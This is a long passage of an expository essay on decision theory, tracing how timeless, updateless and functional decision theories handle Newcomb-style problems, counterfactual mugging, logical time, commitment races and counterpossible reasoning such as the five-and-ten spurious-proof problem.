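Another participant asked how an agent would represent such a fact. With a program, she can start from "the program with this source code outputs Y" and deduce what follows. With a physical event, it seemed, she would need built-in knowledge of the laws of physics, the initial conditions of the universe and her own coordinates. Even then, she would be deducing logical consequences. Nesov answered that she could find the event "the same way you find a way home". A person walking home relies on being in a particular world, without being able to define that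 world or say where she is in it.

A further comment partly supported him. If someone has a detailed physical model of every instance of herself and knows that they all like cake, the commenter argued, she learns nothing more from the statement that her program likes cake. But the commenter couldn't see how to extend this argument to purely mathematical objects, which have no physical instances.

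Nesov's proposal lets us point to a decision without first dividing a brain into program and data, but it leaves open what an event at certain coordinates implies. When Andy supposes that the event goes differently, he has to hold something else fixed. If he holds the whole past fixed, his copy on another planet does what it would have done anyway, and he is reasoning as CDT does. If he counts everything that the event is evidence for, he has to include the gum-chewer's gene as well as the copy, and he is reasoning as EDT does. TDT uses the node for the agent's computation to distinguish the copy from the gene. Without that node, an agent needs some other way to distinguish them, which coordinates don't provide.

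### Computations that exist nowhere

Salamon had described the node as the output of a "Platonic mathematical computation", after Plato's view that mathematical objects exist outside space and time. In the discussion of her post, Nesov made the more general complaint that "platonic computation" had begun to sound to him like "phlogiston", the substance early chemists thought burning materials gave off. Dai answered that his own theory used the concept and seemed to work, at least on simple problems.

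One participant proposed dropping the word "Platonic" and defining a computation as an input to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An objector asked where the machine is that runs in both your head and the Predictor's. When asked what "where" could mean for an abstraction, the objector said this was exactly the difficulty. A process on a computer or in a head is easy to imagine, but an abstraction of that process, on no particular computer and in no particular head, is harder to make sense of. The objector argued that every piece of mathematics anyone has observed has been somewhere, and that the agreement among its many instances is one more regularity in the physical world. Explaining that regularity by a hidden realm of mathematical truths seemed to the objector a modern form of dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate kinds of thing.

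Dai replied that there is no dualism if mathematics is all there is, because the physical world is then itself a mathematical structure and the computation does not exist in a separate realm. He asked why particles moving in a certain pattern could produce conscious experience if the pattern itself, as an abstract object, could not. Nesov thought this was beside the point, because saying that everything is mathematics doesn't explain what happens in a mathematician's head when she does mathematics.

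Dai's view would answer the charge of dualism, but it relies on a far more controversial claim than any TDT requires. It also doesn't help answer Hanson's question. A universe made of mathematics contains Andy's principles, his state of mind and his exact physical state, all as abstract structures, and he still has to know which one to treat as his program.

Nesov's alternative was to relate a process in Andy's head directly to a process in the Predictor's machine through their physical details, without a third thing that both instantiate. Similarly, when we see two similar plants, we can form a representation of each and match the representations, without saying that both plants are instances of one Platonic plant. Nesov also worried about identifying a program with the abstract function it computes, so that two programs count as equal if they always give the same results for the same inputs.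 We often can't find out whether two programs are equal in this sense, and no general method can settle it for every pair. An agent whose choice depended on the answer might be unable to choose.

Dai replied that he had no objection to Nesov's account, and suggested that the confusion came from two meanings of "platonic computation". He thought Nesov had taken the term to mean the function from inputs to results, while Yudkowsky and others had meant something closer to the computation that a brain's network of neurons carries out, described without the underlying physics.

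The clarification affects the verdicts. If the node stands for a network of neurons, someone who reaches Andy's conclusion by a different route runs a different computation, and so does an old friend who predicts him from a rough version of his argument. If it stands for a function, anyone whose answers always match Andy's computes the same function, however she arrives at them. Dai's own theory doesn't require choosing between these readings, because an agent who follows it counts every logical consequence of her output, including the effects on a program written differently from S that always agrees with it, and on one that returns only the first digit of S's output. Like Yudkowsky, Dai relies on a general ability to reason about logical facts, which he calls "mathematical intuition" and doesn't explain.

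Nesov later gave his own reason for identifying the agent with an algorithm. In a comment on *Can you control the past?* by Carlsmith (2021), he observed that an agent's policy, her complete mapping from possible observations to actions, determines how her instances act and also, in general, which instances exist. A Predictor might build a copy of Andy only if it expects that copy to cooperate. Andy then can't start by identifying where the copy decides, because whether the copy exists depends on the policy he is still choosing.

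## 2009 to 2025: choosing a policy, and ordering decisions by computation

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) had earlier posed a puzzle in which an agent's payoff can depend on what she would do in a situation that does not arise. A Predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks her for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would have paid on tails. She first hears of the game when the Predictor truthfully tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. They will never meet again.

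Under CDT, she refuses because paying has no good effects, and under EDT, she refuses because paying would only be bad news. She also refuses under TDT, even though her computation runs in the heads case, where the Predictor works out how she would respond to the request. A TDT agent takes her inputs as given before she compares her options. One of those inputs is that the coin landed tails, so she has already dismissed the heads case when she considers what her output would change.

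Before the toss, she would have preferred to be someone who pays. The expected value of paying on tails is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

while someone who refuses gets nothing either way. She would have signed a contract like the lawyer's, but she didn't know about the game in time. The Predictor need not be perfect. If it is right about payers and refusers alike with probability a, paying is the better plan whenever a is above 0.505.

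### Choosing without updating

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, recommends paying. The agent may not know which program describes the universe, so she keeps a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on, and asks how they would all run if her source code S, given her input X, returned the output Y. She values each possible output by

W(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × D(E)

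Here E is one way all the programs could run, P_Y(E) is its probability supposing that S returns Y, and D(E) is its desirability. She returns the Y with the highest total.

The agent uses X to find the places where her output makes a difference, not to remove programs from the list or change their probabilities. In Nesov's puzzle, S receives the input "tails, please pay" when the Predictor actually asks, if the coin lands tails, and inside the Predictor's forecast, if it lands heads. Paying costs her $100 in the first case and earns her $10,000 in the second. Both cases keep their probability of one half, so paying has an expected value of $4,950.

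Such an agent can still learn from experience. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. As the balls come out one by one, the agent states the probability that the next is red and scores points for accuracy. Suppose the first ball is red. What she says next affects her score only in the runs that began with a red ball, and in those runs four of the nine remaining balls are red. Her best answer is therefore 4/9, the same as if she had updated on the first ball. UDT differs from updating only when, as in Nesov's puzzle, her response to one observation affects what happens if she observes something else.

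### The case against paying

Many people who discussed the puzzle objected that the coin has already landed. One defender of paying asked them to imagine the Predictor saying instead that it would have given them $10,000 if it hadn't found that they would refuse to pay on tails. They would then wish they were the sort of person who pays. An opponent can agree and still point out that someone who sees tails knows she is not in that situation. The two sides disagree in the same way about the lawyer's contract.

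A symmetrical version of the game gives a stronger argument for paying. The Predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who would pay in both cases is certain to gain $9,900, and one who would refuse in both is certain to gain nothing. Refusing is therefore the worse policy, although each refusal, taken alone, saves $100.

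Another objection is that a second Predictor might exist that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse the first one. Let p be the probability of meeting the second Predictor instead of the first. The policy of paying the first is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 percent. An agent who meets the first Predictor knows which one she has met, but UDT requires her to use the p she had beforehand. One participant asked why anyone would rely on an old probability when she has a better one. In practice p is probably tiny, since nobody has a particular reason to expect the second Predictor. Still, the example shows how much UDT's advice depends on the probabilities the agent starts with.

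### One choice for every input

Dai's first version of UDT chose one output for the input the agent had received. In 2010 he found a case it could not handle. The Predictor copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

Copy 1 has to work out what her choice implies about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 chooses the same letter, both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses the other letter, both are worth $10, so she may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

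Dai's solution was to have the agent set her input aside at first and compare complete policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | $0 |
| Second | B | B | $0 |
| Third | A | B | $10 |
| Fourth | B | A | $10 |

The third and fourth policies tie. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way, for example by choosing the third. Each then looks up her own number and does what the policy prescribes. This version is called UDT 1.1, and the earlier one UDT 1.0.

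Under UDT 1.1, it is hard to identify a moment of decision. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that the search for the best policy does not depend on any input, and that an agent who remembers the result never has to repeat it. When she faces Newcomb's boxes, she only looks up what the policy prescribes. That look-up happens at a particular time, but her choice is settled by the search, which gives the same result whenever and wherever she runs it. Spohn had to explain how an agent who first hears of the game at the boxes could already have decided. UDT 1.1 needs no such explanation, because she does not have to have the policy in mind before the forecast.

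People nevertheless explain the theory in terms of time. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent who behaves as if she had made every commitment she would have liked to make beforehand. In a problem with a coin toss, "beforehand" means before the toss. But Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, replaces the coin with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. The answer was always fixed, so "beforehand" has to mean before a certain computation finishes, while the agent still doesn't know the digit. An agent who knew all of mathematics from the start would never have been in that position.

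### Logical time

In *Logical Time*, Demski (2018) proposed an informal way to talk about this kind of "before". A chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on the result of the imagined game, so it comes later in logical time. In general, one computation comes after another if it uses the other's result as an input.

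Logical time and clock time can put the same events in different orders. A Predictor that simulates the agent uses the output of her computation to decide whether to fill the box. The forecast therefore comes after her output in logical time, even though the Predictor made it the night before she chose.

An agent with a fast enough computer could reverse this order by simulating the Predictor, finding out whether the box is full, and then choosing. If she takes both boxes whatever she finds, a Predictor that understands agents like her will leave the box empty, even if it can't follow all her calculations, and she will miss out on the million because of her extra computing power.

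Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, suggests that the agent think briefly, choose a policy for using the results of longer thought, and only then think for longer. If the first stage is short enough, the Predictor can reproduce it and will respond to the policy she chooses there. Her best policy is to take one box even after she has worked out what is inside. A comment on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* makes the more general point that an agent can benefit from committing early in logical time, so that even a Predictor with little computing power can know what she will do.

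### Two programs play Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 1 for you, 3 for the other |
| You go straight | 3 for you, 1 for the other | 0 for you, 0 for the other |

Suppose the drivers are computer programs that can read each other's code. A responsive program simulates its opponent and does the opposite. A stubborn program goes straight without reading its opponent's code.

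When the two play each other, the responsive program simulates the stubborn one going straight, so it swerves and gets 1, while the stubborn program gets 3. The stubborn program's output comes first in logical time because the responsive program uses it as an input. Clock time doesn't affect the result, and the responsive program would still get 1 if it finished its simulation and submitted "swerve" a week before anyone switched the stubborn one on.

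Two stubborn programs crash and get 0 each. Two responsive programs never finish, because each begins by simulating the other, which begins by simulating the first. Each comes after the other in logical time, so the ordering contains a loop. Their programmers could add a time limit after which the programs swerve, and each would then get 2. But a programmer choosing between "stubborn" and "responsive" would then face the payoffs in the table, with "stubborn" in place of going straight, so the programmers would be playing Chicken instead of the drivers.

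*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes the result as a race in which agents want to commit themselves as soon as possible. What counts as "first" depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits. An agent that keeps thinking may discover that its opponent has already committed to going straight, which would make swerving its best response, so it has a reason to commit before it finds out. If it thinks its opponent is responsive with probability r, being stubborn is worth 3r and being responsive is worth 1 + r, so it should be stubborn if r is above one half. If both agents put r above one half, they will crash, although each made the best choice given its own probabilities.

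Yudkowsky, replying to Soto, denied that an updateless agent should ever fear information, because she can learn whatever she likes and then react as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent's earlier self still has to decide whether her later actions should depend on what she learns. If they do, she avoids crashing into stubborn opponents, but she also gives opponents a reason to be stubborn. Soto thinks no general rule can settle this trade-off, because the right answer depends on the agent's beliefs about the others, and different agents will start with different beliefs.

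One commenter proposed punishing stubborn programs. The two programs would first try to agree to choose at random which of them swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. If one turns out to be stubborn, the other goes straight with probability q, even though this lowers its own payoff. The stubborn program then gets 3 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than 2 if q is above one third. This works if both programmers accept the same idea of a fair agreement. Soto pointed out that a programmer with a different idea of fairness could punish this one in turn. In a similar example from Kokotajlo, two agents each resolve to punish bullying, but they define a bullying demand slightly differently and end up at war.

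### What puts one computation before another?

Demski discouraged attempts to define logical time formally, but did offer a simple model. In it, a machine proves every theorem in order of proof length, and that order serves as the order of time. If a Predictor reasons in a stronger logic than the agent, it may find a short proof of what she will do. The agent, reasoning in her weaker logic, sees only that the forecast comes early in the order, so she treats it as settled. But she would do better to act as if she controlled the forecast, so proof length gives the wrong order for her decision.

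Scott Garrabrant, a frequent collaborator of Demski's, hoped to remove the loops by distinguishing levels of detail. In Newcomb's problem the agent's choice seems to come before the Predictor fills the box, since the Predictor responds to it, and also after, since she makes it the next morning. Garrabrant suggested that two different things are involved:

Abstract model of the choice → Closed box → Choice in full physical detail

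The loop disappears, but ordinary causal graphs don't easily allow this order. Exactly how the agent's arm moves determines whether she takes one box or two, so the abstract description of her choice is a function of the detailed one. The natural arrow therefore runs from the detailed description to the abstract one, the opposite of the order needed here. If one draws the abstraction first anyway, one could also add a second copy of it after the detailed choice, and nothing in the graph would explain why the first copy rather than the second belongs before the box.

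In the 2021 AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant says that the part of Pearl's theory he likes best doesn't allow variables that are functions of one another. His alternative describes the possible worlds as combinations of independent factors. One variable comes before another if the factors needed to determine the first are among those needed to determine the second. An abstraction never needs more factors than the detail it summarises, so it never comes later. This gives the order he wanted between abstraction and detail, but it doesn't explain how an agent could discover the right factors for her own computation. Garrabrant also doubts that every loop should be removed. When two programs cooperate because each has proved that the other will, he thinks the loop is an important part of what happens.

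Wentworth (2022), in *Against Time in Agent Models*, starts from a programming problem. Two processes share a database. The first changes an entry from "foo" to "bar" and then writes "bar" to a second location, the cache. The second reads the entry and then copies what it read to the cache. If the second reads "foo" just before the change and writes to the cache last, the cache ends up out of date. Each process has its own order of steps, but there is no fixed order between a step of one and a step of the other. The processes therefore have no common timeline, only a partial order, in which some pairs of steps are ordered and others are not. Wentworth represents this as a graph of small computations linked by arrows, with no loops, and treats the agent as part of the graph.

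A commenter objected that the example does not fit the graph. In a causal graph, each node depends only on its parents and independent noise, but the cache's contents depend on which process acted first.

The proposal also supports the computation view less than its vocabulary suggests, because its nodes are particular runs of computations, and the Predictor's simulation is a different run from the agent's deliberation. An agent who intervenes on her own part of the graph does not change the simulation, so she takes both boxes. She also has to know which part of the graph she is. Wentworth suggests looking for a boundary that separates the agent from everything else, but adds that this is "not-quite-right". So Hanson's question about which part of the world is the agent's program also applies to the graph.

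### Agents who can't plan for everything

UDT at first looked like a clear advance. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai recalls that it seemed to solve several problems at once, and that nobody knew then how long its open problems would remain unsolved.

One of these problems is size. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) emphasises that an agent who is part of the world has to reason with models small enough to fit inside the agent. Even ten yes-or-no observations give 1,024 possible inputs. With two available acts for each input, there are 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, a 309-digit number that is too large for any agent to compare them one by one.

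Demski's two-stage method avoids the full search, but someone must choose how long the first stage lasts. An agent who stops too early chooses her policy with beliefs that are close to random, while one who continues too long learns the digit of pi that she needed not to know. Demski called the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on this choice. A commenter on Soto's post preferred a simple rule that agents update on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent following this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking, but she would refuse to pay in the version with pi, which the commenter was willing to accept. Soto doubted that the two kinds of information can be sharply separated and that other agents would respect the distinction.

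Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask when an updateless agent who could rewrite her own program would choose not to. They prove that for UDT 1.1, rewriting is never strictly better if the agent's payoff depends only on her outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting herself, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the two have the same payoff.

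They find this result unsatisfying because one calculation has fixed everything the agent will do, so she never has to trust a later self whose choices she can't foresee. Real agents do have to trust their later selves in this way, because they work out much of what to do as they go along.

UDT 1.0 resembles them more closely, since it chooses one response at a time, but an agent using it can have a reason to rewrite herself. Suppose she presses a red or a green button, forgets which she pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that it is her second turn. She gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If on each turn she thinks it more than two-thirds likely that she presses red on the other, she will press red both times and get $5. She would get $10 if she chose both responses together, as UDT 1.1 does.

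Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assumption, and admit that their result then relies too heavily on that assumption. Their last theorem uses narrower assumptions. The agent may change only one response each time she rewrites herself. She knows that she will follow UDT 1.0 on other occasions, but not what it will tell her to do. She must also expect her later choice to be at least as good as the best response she could pick for it now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Under these and some further conditions, she has no reason to rewrite herself. This agent is more realistic than one following UDT 1.1, but she still knows more about her future choices than a limited reasoner could.

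They also ask what such a reasoner should do about her poor early beliefs, and use a variant of Nesov's puzzle to describe the behaviour they want. The coin is biased by an amount the agent doesn't know, and she sees some practice tosses first. The stakes are $10 and $100. UDT 1.1 tells her to update on the practice tosses exactly as far as the Predictor does. If the Predictor considers only what she would do after the tosses she actually saw, she should use them as evidence and pay unless the probability of the losing side is above 10/11. If the Predictor instead averages over every series of tosses she might have seen, she should ignore the evidence and pay.

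They would like an agent to treat the results of her own thinking in the same way, acting as if she had updated on them whenever that is an advantage. They do not yet know how to build such an agent, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when she has just worked something out for herself.

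## 2010 to 2020: supposing that a fixed computation gives a different output

In timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent asks what would happen if her computation gave each of several outputs. The computation has only one output, so supposing any other means supposing something logically impossible (a counterpossible). Yudkowsky's defence is that she doesn't yet know which of her options are impossible. This may justify asking the question, but she still needs a way to answer it.

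Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, and since Alexei is outside it, he can work out what it would show for any series of presses. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to affect. She has no such function to try different inputs on, and her action is itself a fact about that world. If she knows herself well enough to predict what she will do, it is unclear how she can reason about the actions she won't take.

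Conditional probability, the tool of evidential decision theory (EDT), doesn't help her. The probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If she is certain that she won't do A, both numbers on the right are zero, and 0/0 has no value. Leaving her slightly uncertain doesn't help. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) shows this with a choice between $1 and $100. Suppose the agent almost always takes the $1. She takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray strikes her brain and reverses her choice, and she then needs a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Given that she takes the $100, she almost certainly ends up $900 poorer, so EDT recommends taking the $1. Her probabilities are accurate, but she can't learn from them what she needs to know, which is what would happen if she took the $100 because it is more money.

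### Drescher's difficulty

While working on his own decision theory, Gary Drescher found that an agent who reasons about herself can contradict herself even in a trivial choice. Suppose she can perform any one of seven actions, numbered 1 to 7, each worth its own number. She evaluates action 7 and gets 7. Then she supposes that she performs action 6. Because she knows that she always chooses an action at least as good as every other, she concludes that action 6 must be worth at least 7, although it is worth 6.

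Her inference is valid, but its premises cannot all be true. She can't choose action 6, always choose the best action, and have a better action available. To evaluate an option she will reject, she has to give up one of the other premises, and what she imagines depends on which one she gives up.

Yudkowsky answered Drescher in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). In TDT's graph, an arrow runs from the agent's comparison of the options to her output. Intervening on the output cuts that arrow, so she can't infer anything about what action 6 is worth from supposing that she outputs "action 6". The arrows from her output to her copies and predictors remain, so she can still infer what they would do. This answer depends on having the graph. When Yudkowsky later tried to answer Hanson without a list of the agent's copies, the agent could again infer an action's worth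 from supposing that she outputs it, and he had no settled way to block that inference.

Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the mistake. He had meant the example to show that any theory of choice must specify what to hold fixed. He proposed that the agent choose which facts to ignore, picking whichever set leads to the best outcome, and repeat this until her choice stops changing. Yudkowsky objected that the result depends on the theory she starts with. If she starts with causal decision theory (CDT), she will end up with the form of TDT that works only for future forecasts, and repeating the procedure will never improve it.

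### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant use an even simpler choice to show what can happen without an intervention. A computer program may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules of the game, and it decides as follows:

1. It spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y."
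2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

One would expect it to take the $10. In fact, if the search is long enough, it always takes the $5.

The reason involves two facts about logic. The first is that mathematicians count "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. The second is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can prove basic facts about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

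Let P be the sentence "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." Suppose there is a proof of P. The program will find it, compare $5 with $0, and take the $5. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10 and the "if" clause is therefore false. So a proof of P would make P true. The program's logic is strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P itself, and the program finds that proof and takes the $5.

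Each of these steps is valid. The program rejects the $10 because of a conditional that is true only because the program rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of such a conditional a spurious proof. A longer search doesn't help, since searching for long enough is how the program finds the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the program never takes the $10 and so never gets evidence of what would follow.

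They admit that they biased the example by making the $10 the default and the $5 the response to a proof. One could instead write a program that looks for any proof about what both bills are worth and then takes the better one. Its choice would then depend on which proof it found first.

A person choosing between the bills doesn't make this error. She knows she will leave the $5 behind, but she doesn't conclude from this that taking it would have earned her nothing, or a million dollars. The "if" in her thought "if I took the $5" has a different meaning from the mathematician's "if", and a theory of counterpossibles would have to define that meaning.

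One remedy is to prevent the program from predicting its own action with certainty. Under the "chicken rule", a program that proves it will take one action immediately takes another. Programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements run into the same problem, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses the equivalent remedy for them. Such a program can occasionally choose an action at random, so that it tries every action and has some evidence about each.

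This works for the two bills, because the $10 is worth the same however the program comes to take it. It may not work in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent normally takes both boxes, but occasionally makes a random choice to take only the closed box, which the Predictor can't foresee. Each time, the Predictor will have expected her to take both and left the closed box empty. She will conclude from her record that taking one box earns nothing, and will go on taking both. The cosmic ray misled the agent in the same way, since her only evidence about an option came from occasions when she had not chosen it for a reason.

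### Drawing the graph or searching for a proof

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein try to state exactly how an agent should reason about an output she doesn't give, first using graphs and then using proofs. Both attempts start from a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

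In the graph, every algorithm has a node of its own. The program cooperates with its twin for the same reason that exact copies do under TDT. The method also seems to extend to inexact copies. Suppose the opponent does the same as the program 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. We add a node for this random element, with an arrow to the opponent's move, and calculate

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

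Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The program should cooperate.

The arithmetic is easy because somebody has already drawn the graph. Soares and Fallenstein can't say how a program would draw it from a description of the world. The program would have to separate algorithms from the hardware that runs them, and recognise its own algorithm in another programming language or in disguise. With the 80 percent opponent, it would also have to work out that the opponent's behaviour consists of the program's own algorithm plus some noise.

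Even with all the nodes in place, the program needs a rule for how changing one affects the others. An algorithm that copies the program's move clearly changes with it. It is much less clear what happens to an algorithm that never refers to the program but tends to agree with it, or to one that relies on a rough model of the program.

The second attempt uses no graph. The whole environment, including the program, is a computation, so the program can look for proofs about that computation's output. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it checks its actions for a proof of "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

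Against its twin, the program first searches for a proof that cooperating or defecting leads to a payoff of 3. No such proof exists, because both players make the same move. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. It never has to find its twin in the environment or decide what counts as a copy. If the logic can prove that two parts of the environment always give the same output, the proof takes this into account.

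This program also takes the $10. It looks first for a proof that some action earns $10, and there is an obvious one for taking the $10 bill. Spurious proofs can't mislead it in the same way. If the logic could prove that the program won't take a certain action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list, since the "if" clause would be false. The program takes the first action for which it finds a proof of that outcome. If it found the spurious proof first, it would take the action that it had supposedly proved it wouldn't take. If it found a proof for another action first, it would get the best outcome anyway. So as long as the logic is sound, the program gets the best outcome that it can prove is available.

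The protection disappears when the program advises others. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine with three possible actions, High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. The machine always does Low. To find the machine's best action, the method looks for a proof that some action leads to 3. It can prove that the machine never does Medium, and therefore that "if it does Medium, it gets 3". If the method checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

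Another limit is that no real computer could carry out the method in full, because it requires knowing for certain when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they wanted to define the best action, not to write a practical program. A more serious problem is that the method needs a proof that an action leads to a definite outcome, and such a proof may not exist when chance plays a part. To handle chance, the program would need the probability of each outcome supposing it takes an action that it doesn't take, which brings back the division by zero.

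They also give an example to show that counterpossibles aren't simply nonsense. P = NP is the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If someone discovered that this was true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That conditional seems correct even if P = NP is false. But in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, so logic alone gives no reason to accept this conditional and reject one in which the encryption stays safe.

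### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the graph method its best-known form as functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks which output of that function would be best. A second paper, by Soares and Levinstein (2017), *Cheating Death in Damascus*, writes the formula in a way that makes the comparison with CDT easy. For CDT, in Pearl's notation for interventions, the value of an option is

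U(A) = Σ P(S | do(act = A)) × D(A, S)

and for FDT it is

F(A) = Σ P(S | do(FDT(P, G) = A)) × D(A, S)

S and D(A, S) mean the same as in the earlier formulas. The new node, FDT(P, G), represents the output of the decision function when its inputs are P, the agent's probabilities, and G, her graph. Since this node is part of G, the graph contains a reference to itself, which is as harmless as the self-reference in TDT's formula.

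The graph shows what they call subjunctive dependence. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune are related in this way, and would be even if humans had built one and aliens the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator, because a different display would have led her to write something different. But if her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

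A blackmail story shows how this notion separates FDT from EDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A Predictor that never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if she either has no termites and would pay, or has termites and would refuse. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

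Given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means that she has them and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore tells her to pay. In FDT's graph, her output has an arrow to the Predictor's forecast, and so to the letter, but none to the termites. If t is the probability of termites, an output of "pay" costs her

t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

on average, because she receives the letter and pays whenever the house is sound. An output of "refuse" costs her t × $1,000,000, so she should refuse. CDT also tells her to refuse, but an agent who follows CDT imagines that if she had paid, the letter would have arrived just the same. An agent who follows FDT imagines that the Predictor would have made a different forecast, and in a house with termites would not have written to her.

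The formula doesn't specify how to construct the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares first considered an operation that would work out, for any mathematical sentence, what the world would be like if it were true. They couldn't define one, so they require the agent to have a graph of the dependencies from the start, much as CDT requires a graph of causes. The graph of dependencies is harder to supply, because Pearl has explained how to discover causes through observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such a method perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Soares and Fallenstein had already described the same gap.

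Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. People can say sensible things about how certain curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false. An agent needs to know only how a prediction of her action would change if her function had a different output, not how to handle every impossible supposition.

They also argue that CDT is no better off. In a deterministic world the agent will perform only one physical act, so a causal theorist who imagines her performing another is also imagining something that can't happen. This is right, but the two kinds of impossibility differ. A different act conflicts with the past together with the laws of physics. We can still describe a consistent world in which the past was slightly different or some small event broke the laws, whereas no consistent world contains a different answer to 678 × 987. But if the Predictor is supposed to be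 perfect, the causal theorist's consistent world has to be one where it makes a mistake on this occasion.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper told a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting for him there. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death is the Predictor. Yesterday it predicted perfectly where you will be tomorrow, and it will go to that city whatever happens. Today it tells you that it is coming for you. You can stay in Damascus, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You die if you and Death are in the same city, and you value your life at $1,000.

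Suppose you follow CDT and are at first 90 percent sure that you will stay. You then think that Death is 90 percent likely to be in Damascus, and since your act can't move it, you calculate

U(stay) = 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

U(flee) = 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

Fleeing looks much better. But once you notice this, you become more confident that you will flee, and so more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. Whenever you are sure of one choice, CDT recommends the other.

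James Joyce's solution is to let your probabilities adjust until they stop changing. If s is the probability that you stay, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − s) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × s − $1. Both are worth $499.50 when s is 0.5005. Soares and Levinstein assume that you then choose with a mental coin that has a 0.5005 probability of telling you to stay, though Joyce permits either choice at this point. With the coin, you pay $1 to flee 49.95 percent of the time, and you die whether you flee or stay.

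Under FDT, Death's destination depends on the output of your decision function. You die in Damascus and get $0 if the output is "stay", but die in Aleppo and lose $1 if it is "flee", so you stay and have no reason to reconsider.

A dollar is not much to lose, so Soares and Levinstein borrow a stronger case from Arif Ahmed. Fleeing is now free, and a man offers to sell you, for $1, a truly random coin that you can flip to choose your city. Death can foresee whether you buy the coin but not how it will land, so buying it gives you an even chance of surviving. Under CDT, the coin is worth $500 − $1 = $499. But staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − s) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × s, and one of these is always at least $500, so you decline the coin and die. Under FDT, staying and fleeing are each worth $0, so you buy the coin.

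Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case that depends only on dominance. Instead of going to either city, you can now pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you survive there, you live for ever, which you value at $1,000. If you die there, you talk with the gods, which you value at $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
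|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
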